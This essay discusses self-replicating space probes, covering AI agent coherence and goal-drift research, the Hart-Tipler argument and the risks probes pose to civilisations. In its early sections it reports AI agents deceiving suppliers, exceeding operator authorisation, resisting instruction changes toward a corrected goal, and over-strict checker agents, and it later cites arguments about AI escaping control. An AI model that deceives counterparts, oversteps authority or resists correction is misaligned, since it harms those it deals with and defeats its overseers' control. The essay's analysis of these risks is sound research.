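An agent can lose track of what it is doing even when every task is easy. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested this with a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to order products by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A second agent stood in for the person or robot that would do the physical work. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

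Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218. One person who tried the task for five hours ended with $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, and Sonnet's worst ended with $476. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated an order as delivered before the goods had arrived, so it couldn't stock the machine. It also misread the bankruptcy rule, announced that the business had closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued.

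The original mistake was small, and a person could have fixed it by waiting for the delivery. An agent running a probe could make a similar mistake if it planned a copy around a shipment of chips that hadn't arrived. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone might not prevent them.

Newer models do much better. In *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, which also ran the original test, agents run the business for a simulated year and are scored on their final bank balance. Epoch AI's description of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, lists added difficulties, including dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, plus or minus $1,074. An early collapse in even one of those runs would probably have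 made the margin much larger, so collapses like those of 2025 seem to have become rarer among the best models.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's average, but nobody has tested this. Newer models also don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5. The final balances don't show why. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer test of agents that run vending machines, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. An agent that forgets its orders could end up with the same amount as one that remembers everything but sets bad prices.

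A high score can also hide bad behaviour. Andon Labs found that all three models in its September test deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to conceal duplicate shipments. All three stayed focused on making money, so the deception wasn't a failure of coherence. A probe could likewise pursue growth reliably for years and still ignore limits that its owners considered obvious. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed several 2026 incidents outside such simulations in which AI agents did more than their operators had authorised.

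A simulated year is also much easier on a machine than a real one, since a run of the original test took only five to ten hours and nothing in it wore out. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), AI agents made all the business decisions for seven real vending machines in company offices, but people could restock them and do other physical jobs for a fee. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, also from Andon Labs, AIs invent and run real businesses. One, which sells funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so this is weak evidence about long-term ability, but it shows that a good score in a simulation can be far from success outside it.

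### Goal drift in AI agents

An agent can also stay competent while its goal changes. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails then argued for the opposite goal, without ever directly ordering the agent to change. The drift score was

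GD = φ_b − φ_e

where φ_b is the share of the budget that went into the right stocks without pressure, and φ_e is the share with it. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and negative values count as 0.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents supposed to maximise profits scored 0.51 to 0.93, and those supposed to minimise emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. More forceful wording reduced drift for every model, which is encouraging for a probe's owners because wording is easy to change. However, it helped less when an agent had to switch from one goal to another.

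To test whether agents drift from their goals, Arike and colleagues told them to make profits first, as a means to an end, and then switch to reducing emissions. A self-replicating probe would face the same kind of switch when it had made enough copies and had to start its mission. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents usually drifted more through inaction, buying the right new stocks but failing to sell the old ones. A probe that drifted this way would start its survey but leave its copying machinery running.

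The drift seems to come partly from imitation. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-making phase with an equally long string of one repeated token, which gave the agent no examples to follow, most drift scores were much lower. When they filled the agent's past replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. Most of the correlations in this second experiment weren't statistically significant, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, a probe that had spent decades copying itself would have a very long record of copying to imitate.

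Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on newer models. With forceful instructions, all except the old GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. They then had each model take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 rounds, with GPT-4o mini's whole record visible to it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had barely drifted on their own, continued the drift and increased it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version that also involved switching goals.

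This is a risk for any probe that passes its records on to its copies, and error correction wouldn't help. Owners could reduce it by passing on the plans and measurements but not the record of decisions, though the copies would lose some useful experience. The experiment used only ten runs per model. In a second setting, where agents ranked hospital patients for treatment, the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the situation. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected.

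A factory run by several agents could also drift if some agents put their own role ahead of the overall task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this behavior, for example in a checker that rejects results that are already good enough. Such a checker would slow a probe's copying, and one that gave too much weight to speed would let bad parts through.

An agent that resists drift from its goal may also refuse a correction. Menon and colleagues tested this by changing the agent's instructions from profits to emissions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT models switched at once, including GPT-5.1, which was also the model that best resisted drift. An agent can therefore both resist drift and accept correction, at least in a short simulation.

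The GPT models seem to have managed this by distinguishing between sources of instructions. In a separate test, a user's message contradicted the goal in the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before it starts work. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. A probe that behaved this way could ignore stray messages and still accept a correction from its owners, though a forged update would remain a danger.

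## What the absence of alien probes shows

The Galaxy is old enough for another civilisation to have launched a self-replicating probe long ago. If such probes spread as their advocates expect, some should be in the solar system by now, but astronomers have found none. In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart concluded that no other technological civilisation exists in the Galaxy, because no visitors have been found on Earth. Hart had living settlers in mind, and in 1980 Tipler applied the argument to self-replicating machines.

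### The argument and its timescale

The Hart-Tipler argument is a deduction from four premises:

1. It is possible to build self-replicating probes that travel between stars.
2. If other technological civilisations had arisen in the Galaxy, at least one would have launched such probes long ago.
3. The probes would have reached every star by now, including the Sun, and would still be here.
4. No probes are here.

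The absence of alien probes implies that no other technological civilisation arose in the Galaxy early enough to send any. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) recounts Freitas's objection that aliens might not launch probes, that the probes might not be here today, or that we might not have noticed them.

According to Centauri Dreams, Tipler thought the probes would take 300 million years to fill the Galaxy. He assumed rockets no better than those of his day and a universal constructor about as intelligent as a person. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so his probes would average roughly a three-thousandth of the speed of light, including stops. Even at that speed, they would fill the Galaxy in only about 2% of its age.

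Hart's own figure was 650,000 years, which, according to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, assumed ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light and no delay while settlers built new ones. Allowing for some delay raises the time to about two million years. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that a civilisation travelling continuously at that speed could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. They also cite an estimate that three-quarters of the stars in the Galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun, which would have given many possible civilisations a head start.

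Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated probes that move at about the speed of Voyager 1. A single probe under its own power took about 10 billion years to visit 200,000 stars, but self-replicating probes took 5 to 10 million years. The simulation's assumptions favored the probes. Copying was instant and error-free, every probe always had the others' destinations, and the stars were about 12 times as densely packed as they are near the Sun. The simulated region was only about 190 light years wide. At Voyager's speed, crossing the whole Galaxy would take over three billion years, ten times Tipler's figure but still well within the Galaxy's age.

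Wiley estimated how many probes should be in the solar system. He multiplied the number of societies that have ever existed around different stars, the fraction that launch probes, the number of missions each one launches, and the fraction of the Galaxy each mission reaches. He got between 100 and 100 billion probes. But his lowest value for the number of societies was 100,000, so the calculation assumes that such societies have existed and can't show that they have.

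### Kipping's model of the whole universe

If probes can cross a galaxy quickly, they might also travel to other galaxies. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculated how much of the universe they would have filled by now. His model works like this:

1. Each galaxy has a constant chance λ per billion years of producing a wave of probes. This is the spawn rate.
2. The wave fills its home galaxy almost at once by cosmic standards, then spreads outwards in a sphere at speed u. It never stops.
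3. No wave can begin before a start time t_s. Kipping mainly uses 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, because Earth took that long to produce a technological species. His more cautious value is 7.3 billion years, which adds the 2.8 billion years that passed before the oldest known rocky planets formed.
4. Space expands. Galaxies used to be closer together, so an early wave passed more of them each year than an equally fast wave does today. If a(t) is the scale of the universe at time t compared with today, a wave covers a distance of u/a(t) per year on a map of today's universe.
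5. The model adds up the waves that should have reached a typical galaxy by now. If that expected number is X, and waves start independently, the chance that none has arrived is e^(−X).

The filled fraction of the universe is therefore

f = 1 − e^(−X)

X = λ(t₀ − t_s) + (4π/3) n λ u³ ∫ [∫ dt″/a(t″)]³ dt′

where t₀ is today and n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume on today's map. The first term covers waves that start in the galaxy itself, and the second covers waves from elsewhere. The inner integral runs from a wave's launch at t′ until today, and the outer one adds up all launch times since t_s.

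Probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, with the earlier start time, fill half the universe if about one galaxy in a million has ever produced a wave. With the later start time, it takes one in 240,000. For probes travelling at almost the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. These fractions are small because each wave reaches so many galaxies. On Kipping's assumptions, a wave that set out at the earlier start time at a tenth of light speed would have reached more than three million galaxies by now.

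Because f depends exponentially on λ, filling 99.9% of the universe instead of 50% requires only ten times as many origins, or about one per 100,000 galaxies. Speed has a larger effect because it is cubed in the formula. At a hundredth of the speed of light, filling half the universe would take about one origin per thousand galaxies.

Kipping kept the model simple so that readers could see what drives the result, but it makes the very optimistic assumption that probes can survive trips between galaxies. At the density of galaxies he uses, a typical trip to the next one at a tenth of light speed would take around 100 million years, and nobody knows whether a probe could survive even 10,000 years. The results are better read as a limit on probes that can make such trips than on self-replicating probes in general.

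### Why we couldn't find ourselves in a filled region

Kipping calls a filled region "infected" in the mathematical sense that it has permanently entered a state in which it no longer produces observers like us. The probes could cause this without killing anyone, for example by using up a planet's material before intelligent life evolves there.

This creates a selection effect. Observers like us could not exist in an infected region, so our being in an uninfected one tells us little about how common infected regions are. Even if probes had filled 99.9% of the universe, all such observers would live in the remaining 0.1%. Using a telephone survey to estimate the death rate would have the same problem, because it would reach only living people.

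How much this weakens the argument depends on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you treat yourself as a random pick from the observers who actually exist. Kipping accepts that our existence alone then provides little evidence for or against any value of f, as long as some observers remain. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you also give more weight to theories on which more observers exist. He assumes that civilisations like ours arise in proportion to the spawn rate, so the number of observers is proportional to

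λ × e^(−kλ)

where k collects everything in X except λ. A low spawn rate means few civilisations arise, and a high one means probes leave them nowhere to arise. The number peaks when kλ = 1, which makes the universe about 63% filled. On this reasoning, our existence is mild evidence that such probes do exist somewhere, the opposite of what Hart and Tipler concluded.

That result relies on the assumed link between civilisations and probes, and philosophers haven't agreed on which kind of reasoning is right. Kipping also takes the present date as given. Counting observers across all of time might favour universes that produce many civilisations and soon fill up, but he acknowledges that his model is too simple to work that out.

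The selection effect applies only to probes that prevent observers from arising. If probes had mined the asteroid belt and left Earth alone, we would still be here and could see what they had done. We can therefore infer least from our existence about the most destructive probes. For probes that spare inhabited planets, the useful evidence comes from searching the solar system.

### Could the probes have missed us?

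In 1998 the physicist Geoffrey Landis suggested that interstellar expansion could leave gaps. As Wiley describes the model, each new colony has about five neighbours within reach and a one in three chance of ever sending out colony ships. If that chance is below a critical value, colonies that never send ships eventually surround those that do, and the expansion ends. Above that value, expansion can continue indefinitely but still leaves unvisited pockets, and Earth could be in one.

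Wiley found that small changes to the model remove the gaps. When he let colonies die, others could expand through the places they left and fill the whole space, unless colonies died too quickly. When he gave each colony a 1% chance per time step of changing its mind about whether to expand, colonies always filled the space eventually. Gaps that depend on every surrounding colony staying at home for billions of years therefore seem unlikely.

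Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues produced gaps in a more realistic way. They allowed for the movement of stars, which carry settlements with them, and found that an expansion would cross the Galaxy within about 300 million years even with slow ships. After that, settlements die out and neighbours replace them. If a settlement takes an average time T_l to found another and lasts for a time T_s, the settled share of suitable systems levels off at

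X = 1 − T_l/T_s.

If founding a new settlement takes half as long as a settlement lasts, half the suitable systems are empty at any moment. In one example, where 3% of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years, Earth has roughly a 10% chance of having had no settlers in the past million years. In another, where settlements survive only in a few clusters, the chance is 89%.

A million years is a short period to consider for probes. It makes sense for settlers on Earth, where erosion and the movement of the crust destroy evidence. Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that we would be unlikely to find artefacts or fossils of a civilisation more than four million years old. But the Moon has almost no erosion, so a machine there could remain recognisable for much longer. If the 89% chance of no visit applied independently to each million years, the chance of no visit in 100 million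 years would be about one in 100,000.

Ellery objects that these models describe settlers looking for somewhere to live, whereas probes explore and need only raw materials. This seems right. At the stellar density Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use, a typical star has about ten others within 10 light years, and most of those probably have some rock and metal. A probe would therefore have far more places to go than a settler who needed a habitable planet. But manufacturing errors, predators or a built-in generation limit can end a line of probes, so gaps in their spread are still possible.

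In 1926, the mathematical biologist Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who publish n papers falls roughly as 1/n². *Fermi and Lotka* (Peacock, 2018) suggests that the number of species surviving n serious threats might follow a similar power law, and that the spread of probes might too. Peacock calls this a working hypothesis, and his evidence is an analogy with publishing, sport and business.

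Even if he is right about the power law, it wouldn't do much to stop self-copying probes. Suppose a line of probes faces one threat per doubling and the share that survives n threats is 1/n². After 36 doublings, there would still be about 50 million probes, compared with about 69 billion without losses. The power law would matter more before launch, because it could greatly reduce the number of civilisations that last long enough to build a probe.

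The other explanations are that civilisations might choose not to launch self-replicating probes or, as Ivliev proposes, might expand quietly. A single civilisation that chose differently could still fill the Galaxy. A quiet probe might also be in the solar system already. According to Nicholson and Forgan, Freitas imagined one that camouflages itself to test whether a species has the technology or intelligence to find it and talk to it.

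### How little of the solar system anyone has searched

*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* compares finding a probe 1 to 10 metres across to finding a needle in a thousand-ton haystack. According to that 2011 analysis, the Earth's surface is the best-searched place, though even there caves, jungles and the oceans leave gaps. Elsewhere, existing maps miss anything small. The table gives the finest detail these maps show, according to Vidal and colleagues.

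| Body | Finest detail on existing maps |
|---|---|
| Moon | 0.5 metres |
| Mars | 100 metres overall, 1 metre for 1% of the surface |
| Mercury | 250 metres |
| Venus | 1 kilometre |
| Moons of Uranus | 10 kilometres |

The NASA group's lunar factory, a disc 120 metres across, would show up clearly in pictures of the Moon, but the same factory on Mercury or Venus would be too small to see. Computer programs have picked out the Apollo 15 landing site in images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, but nobody has systematically searched the whole collection for artefacts.

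Searches in open space have been just as limited. *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) calls the completeness of searches for artefacts in the solar system "extremely low", although astronomers could do many of them with existing instruments. According to *A glint in the eye* (2021), astronomers have to some degree checked the Lagrange points, where a spacecraft needs little fuel to hold its position, and found nothing.

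Researchers dispute one possible sighting. Beatriz Villarroel's group found nine points of light on a photograph of the sky taken at Palomar Observatory in April 1950, seven years before the first artificial satellite. The points were missing from pictures taken half an hour earlier and six days later. In a larger set of such flashes, the group found fewer than expected inside the Earth's shadow, which would make sense if they were sunlight reflecting off objects in orbit. But other researchers attribute some of the flashes to flaws in the photographic plates, and a 2026 reanalysis challenges the result about the shadow. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also uses the Earth's shadow, to filter out human satellites in modern images, but so far only as a proof of concept.

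Ellery suggests looking for the remains of industry instead of the probe itself. Traces of asteroid mining would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes, so he prefers the Moon, where he thinks a probe could have built nuclear reactors. Splitting uranium produces neodymium-144 and caesium-137, which decays into barium-137. Reactor waste would therefore have unusual ratios of thorium-232 to neodymium-144 and barium-137. All three occur naturally, so a search would have to find ground where the ratios differed greatly from those in the surrounding rock.

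He also proposes that a probe might have buried an artefact on the Moon, along with asteroid material, as compensation for the resources it took. He suggests a universal constructor. This relies on a guess that aliens would want to compensate for what they took, so failing to find such an artefact would be very weak evidence against a visit. Failing to find reactor waste would be somewhat stronger evidence, but only against probes that used reactors on the Moon.

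### What an empty solar system rules out

Vidal and colleagues call Hart and Tipler's argument flawed because people have barely searched. That is a good objection if the solar system might contain one small, inactive probe. It is much weaker for probes that keep multiplying. If k machines are scattered at random and a search covers a fraction s of the places they could be, the chance of missing them all is

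(1 − s)^k.

A search of 1% of the solar system would miss a single probe 99% of the time. It would miss all of 100 probes about 37% of the time, and all of 1,000 only about once in 23,000 searches. Probes might cluster or hide, but we would almost certainly have noticed a population that had turned much of the asteroid belt into machines. We can therefore be fairly confident that no aggressive replicator of this kind reached the solar system long ago and is still here.

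It is much harder to work out why no such probe is here. Perhaps nobody can build interstellar replicators, perhaps other civilisations could but never launched any, or perhaps there are no other civilisations. The solar system would be empty in all three cases, so finding it empty gives no reason to prefer one explanation over another. If 10,000 civilisations had arisen in the Galaxy, the absence would suggest that fewer than about one in 10,000 sent an aggressive probe that reached us. But that would be true whether such probes were impossible or every civilisation had decided against launching one.

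Other evidence could help distinguish between the explanations. If engineers on Earth built a working replicator and sent it to another star, we would know that such probes are possible. Detecting another civilisation would rule out the explanation that we are alone and make it more likely that something prevents or discourages launches.

The absence of alien probes is even weaker evidence about expansion within one solar system. If machines can't survive the trip between stars, many civilisations could have filled their own asteroid belts with replicators without any reaching us. Ellery reports that infrared searches have found no stars surrounded by energy collectors, but those searches would probably miss expansion this small. Even if machines turned our whole asteroid belt into collectors as heavy as those in Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury calculation, they would catch only about 0.03%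 of the Sun's light.

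## The danger to a civilisation that meets the probes

Self-replicating probes would first meet the civilisation that launched them. That civilisation has some advantages over others, because it wrote the probes' goals, knows how they work and, at least at first, makes their chips. But it is also the nearest, and the probes' software may contain a detailed record of where it is and what it depends on. People on Earth would be in this position if they launched probes into the asteroid belt, whether or not aliens exist.

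Probes could harm a civilisation in four ways:

- **Competition.** They use up matter or sunlight that it needs. This takes only rapid growth and goals that leave the civilisation out.
- **Deliberate destruction.** Someone builds them to destroy rivals. This takes a hostile builder, a weapon and a way to recognise targets.
- **Drift.** Harmless probes become harmful. The change has to make them dangerous without stopping them from working.
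- **Pre-emptive attack.** One side attacks because it fears the other. Neither has to be hostile at the start, but the attacker must believe that striking first would help.

### Matter and sunlight

Moving asteroids is a more immediate danger to people on Earth than losing the asteroid belt, which would hardly affect them today because industry gets almost nothing from it. A mining probe could send an asteroid into Earth through a steering error. If the asteroid were a kilometre across and hit at 20 km a second, it would release as much energy as 48 billion tonnes of TNT, more than ten times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons.

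Ellery isn't convinced that runaway replication is realistic. In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he says that such machines could spread like a virus, but "only so far as there are resources available". This limit is not very reassuring, because those resources include the whole asteroid belt.

Solar collectors in the belt can't shade Earth, because they are further from the Sun. Collectors closer in could. A planet's effective temperature is the temperature at which it radiates as much energy as it absorbs, and it follows the fourth root of the absorbed power. For Earth it is about 255 kelvin, so if collectors block a share b of the sunlight, it becomes

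T = 255 × (1 − b)^(1/4).

Blocking 10% of sunlight would lower Earth's effective temperature to about 248 kelvin, a drop of roughly 7 °C. The surface would probably cool by more, because ice would spread and reflect more sunlight, and colder air would hold less water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. The last ice age was about 6 °C colder than today. In some climate models, the oceans freeze all the way to the equator when sunlight falls by 6 to 10%.

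Earth has little sunlight to spare. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* calculates that all plants, plankton and solar panels together use only about 0.5% of the sunlight absorbed at the surface, but nearly all the rest becomes heat, which keeps the planet warm enough for the plants.

The 7 °C estimate applies only if none of the captured energy reaches Earth. Collectors eventually turn most of the power they use into heat. If they surrounded the Sun evenly inside Earth's orbit and used their power there, Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but a tenth of it would be infrared waste heat, which plants can't use. Earth would cool by the full amount if the collectors beamed their power elsewhere. It would also lose most of the captured energy if they formed a ring in the plane of its orbit, because the ring would shade Earth but radiate heat in every direction.

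Suppose the probes build collectors that weigh as much per square metre as those in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation. Blocking 10% of the sunlight in all directions at Mercury's distance from the Sun would take 5% of Mercury's mass, or seven times the mass of the asteroid belt. A 100-tonne seed would reach that mass after about 57 doublings. Blocking 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would take only about 15 million square kilometres of collectors, placed 1.5 million km from Earth towards the Sun. They would weigh about 60 billion tonnes, which the seed could produce in 29 doublings. Probes built to harm Earth could therefore do so in about half the time that indifferent probes would need.

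Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superintelligent AIs wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight, even though Earth intercepts only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. He compares asking for that share to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion.

His figure is too low for collectors close to the Sun. Because the Sun is wide, a shell at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 850,000 km across for everyone on Earth's day side to see the whole disc. The AI would give up 14 millionths of the Sun's output, equivalent to $2.3 million of Arnault's fortune. An AI that cared about people even slightly could still spare that much, but one that didn't care would have no reason to. We can't infer which kind of AI to expect from the comparison with Arnault, since billionaires turn down most strangers but give a lot of money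 to causes they like.

Competition could make restraint more of a disadvantage. *On Eating the Sun* argues that competing agents would have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines, because having more machines gives an advantage. A handicap of 14 millionths would rarely decide such a contest, but leaving the whole inner solar system to people might, because sunlight is strongest there.

### Hostile and drifted probes

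Probes built to destroy rivals are often called *berserkers*, after the machines that set out to destroy all life in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction stories. A berserker that attacked every technological civilisation would attack its makers too, unless it could recognise them. The makers could give it a map of places to spare, but the map would go out of date as they spread. They could give it a password, but any rival who learned the password would be safe. Using berserkers within one solar system would be especially reckless, because the makers and their enemies might live on the same planet.

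Probes that have drifted from their original design can be just as dangerous even if their builders meant no harm. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) include self-replicating probes among the ways a well-meaning civilisation could accidentally destroy others. They suggest that a faulty design or malicious AI on board could be the cause.

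A mining probe could become dangerous without any change to its main goal if it accepted a smaller safety margin when moving asteroids past Earth, or changed its definition of an uninhabited world. The launching civilisation would be most exposed to such changes, because every probe in its solar system could still reach it, while a civilisation at another star would meet only probes that had survived the trip.

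### Whether it makes sense to attack first

Ellery gives no payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma that he thinks would make civilisations attack on first contact. A standard example looks like this, where higher numbers are better for you:

| | Your neighbour waits | Your neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 3 | 0 |
| **You attack** | 5 | 1 |

Attacking gets you 5 instead of 3 if your neighbour waits, and 1 instead of 0 if your neighbour attacks. Attacking is better for you either way, and the same is true for your neighbour, so you both attack and get 1, although you would both have got 3 by waiting. Ellery concludes that civilisations that don't know how others behave, and don't meet repeatedly, must adopt a "Berserker strategy".

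The payoff of 5 is doubtful. It means that destroying a peaceful neighbour is better than living beside one, even after the cost of the attack and the loss of anything the neighbour could have taught you. If there are plenty of unclaimed asteroids, the gains from an attack are small. Suppose the 5 is really a 2. Waiting is now the best response to a neighbour who waits, and you should attack only if the chance that your neighbour will attack is greater than

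p = (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

Here R is your payoff if both wait, T if only you attack, P if both attack, and S if only your neighbour attacks. With R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 50%. But a civilisation might consider its own extinction far worse than a payoff of 0. If S is −100, the threshold falls to about 1%, so even a civilisation that would prefer peace might attack on a slight suspicion that its neighbour will.

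This still assumes that attacking first protects the attacker, which it doesn't if the target survives and retaliates. Suppose a civilisation has 500 separate sites and an attack has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is less than 1%, and the survivors could rebuild by copying themselves. Baum and colleagues think a pre-emptive strike would be particularly likely early in a civilisation's expansion, because a civilisation becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. Launching self-replicating probes might therefore make a civilisation safer eventually, but give its neighbours a reason to attack before then.

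Distance also makes pre-emption risky for the attacker. An attacker 1,000 light years away sees its target as it was 1,000 years ago. If its probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, they take another 10,000 years to arrive. They would then have to defeat a civilisation that has had 11,000 years to develop beyond what the attacker saw. A probe already hidden in the target's system would not face this delay.

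Repeated contact can make waiting worthwhile even with the original payoffs. If each side waits until the other attacks and then attacks in every later round, waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least 50%. But this only works if the victim survives the first attack. It is also hard between stars, because at 50 light years a reply takes a century. Centauri Dreams makes a similar point about reciprocal altruism, in which one side helps another and expects help later. Within the solar system, replies are quick and a dispute over one asteroid needn't destroy anyone, so people and probes could build a record of keeping agreements, if the probes were able to make them.

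An attacker who can hide has less to fear from retaliation. In the Universe Today article, Ellery points out that a signal reveals its origin, but a civilisation that finds a probe doesn't know who sent it. Self-replication would make the sender even harder to trace, because the probe's metal would come from the system where its parent last mined, which might be many generations of probes away from the sender. The probe's memory might still contain a map that leads back to the sender.

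Potential victims can't easily hide. Earth's radio signals have been spreading for about a century, and its atmosphere has contained plenty of oxygen for hundreds of millions of years. An attacker determined to eliminate every possible rival has had a very long time to notice Earth. An attack within the solar system would also be hard to hide, because only a few governments and companies can launch large spacecraft.

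Ellery's argument therefore works only if the attacker can win with one blow and either has a lot to gain from destroying a peaceful neighbour or greatly fears being attacked. These conditions are most plausible when the target is a civilisation confined to one planet, as ours still is.

### Testing a fixed rule

Probes that are supposed to spare other civilisations need some way to recognise them. Suppose the makers store a simple rule in permanent memory: "leave alone any system that emits radio". Taken literally, it puts every system off limits, because stars emit radio waves and so do planets such as Jupiter. The probe would have to look for artificial signals, which already takes some judgement. If it can do that, the rule gives these results:

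| Civilisation | What the probe does | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Earth in 1000 | Uses the system | About 300 million people get no protection |
| Earth in 1950 | Leaves it alone | The probe has to be close enough for the signals to have reached it |
| Earth today | Leaves it alone | Some digital signals look like noise, and cables carry much of the traffic |
| Machines that communicate by laser | Uses the system | The rule doesn't recognise them |

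A probe 100 light years away in 1950 would have heard nothing from Earth. If it set out for the solar system, it would need to listen again when it arrived and before making each copy. A probe that arrived in the year 1000 would have had about 900 years to fill the asteroid belt before anyone on Earth used radio. The rule doesn't specify whether the probe should dismantle its factories, stop building or carry on once radio use began.

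The rule also protects things its makers might not want to protect. An automatic transmitter could keep a system off limits long after its builders died out. A berserker that used radio would be protected too, and anyone could claim an empty system by leaving a transmitter there.

The rule is even worse for the civilisation that launches the probes. Earth emits radio, so a probe that obeyed the rule couldn't work anywhere in the solar system. If its makers exempted the solar system, the rule would no longer protect them. They would need a separate rule for home, such as a ban on operating inside the orbit of Mars.

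A broader rule could be to avoid any planet with liquid water or oxygen in its air. This would cover Earth at all three dates and barely limit the probes, since they mostly need asteroids. But it would not protect machines living on asteroids, and a probe could obey it while blocking the planet's sunlight. The makers would have to protect what a civilisation depends on as well as the place where it lives.

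A biologist who commented on Centauri Dreams described another approach, which some viruses use. A virus called lambda phage leaves some of the bacteria it infects alive, and they produce a protein that switches off any later phage that tries to infect them. Similarly, the first probe to find a civilisation could leave a marker as a signal for later probes to stay away. The later probes wouldn't have to judge for themselves, but the first would still have to judge correctly. A drifted probe might also ignore the marker.

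The makers could instead let the probe reinterpret the rule according to its purpose. A probe that understood that "emits radio" was a crude way to identify thinking beings would spare the people of the year 1000 and the machines with lasers. But it could also decide that people don't count as thinking beings, or that it could do more good with their resources. Baum and colleagues describe how even unselfish beings, if they value lives regardless of whose they are, might destroy humanity to support a larger number of other lives.

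Letting the probe reinterpret the rule would be safer if it could only add civilisations to the protected list, never remove them. It could also ask its makers about difficult cases, though at another star it would have to wait years for an answer. These safeguards would still fail if the probe redesigned the software that recognises radio signals, because that would change the rule's effect without changing its wording.

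### Aliens as victims, attackers or guardians

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would by default lose control of a superhuman AI if they built one. If they are right, and the AI then spread to other stars, its probes could reach civilisations that had no part in creating it. By Yudkowsky's reasoning about sunlight, those civilisations shouldn't expect it to spare them either.

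That conclusion holds only if an AI escapes control, has goals that call for expansion, and can build probes that survive the trip, and if there is a civilisation in their path. Evidence about whether people can control AI therefore bears only indirectly on the danger to aliens. An AI that destroyed humanity but stayed in the solar system wouldn't threaten them.

Baum and colleagues consider a much wider range of outcomes. Aliens could help by sharing scientific knowledge, advising on how to avoid catastrophe, or solving problems such as hunger and disease. They could also go unnoticed or be a mild nuisance. They could harm humanity deliberately, by attacking, or accidentally, such as by spreading disease or causing human cultures to collapse on meeting a far more advanced one. Baum and colleagues list many harmful scenarios but don't estimate how likely each one is, and they warn readers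 not to treat the length of the list as evidence that harm is likely.

Baum and colleagues' most optimistic argument is that civilisations that grow exponentially tend to collapse, so those that last long enough to meet us have probably learned restraint and would be less likely to need our resources. They allow for an exception, a civilisation that expands as fast as it sustainably can and consumes whatever is in its way. Ellery objects that limits on the growth of civilisations are irrelevant to self-replicating probes, which keep spreading as long as they copy themselves faster than they fail. This is a good objection, because a civilisation could collapse after launch while its probes kept copying themselves.

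Probes could also deliberately avoid interfering. Under the *zoo hypothesis*, aliens know about Earth but leave it alone. Kipping cites the objection that this requires a shared culture across the whole Galaxy, which seems contrived given the Galaxy's size and the limited speed of signals. The objection is weaker for a single line of probes with a fixed design, because they could all inherit the same rule and follow it without communicating. But they would also have to stop any other civilisation that wanted to break the rule.

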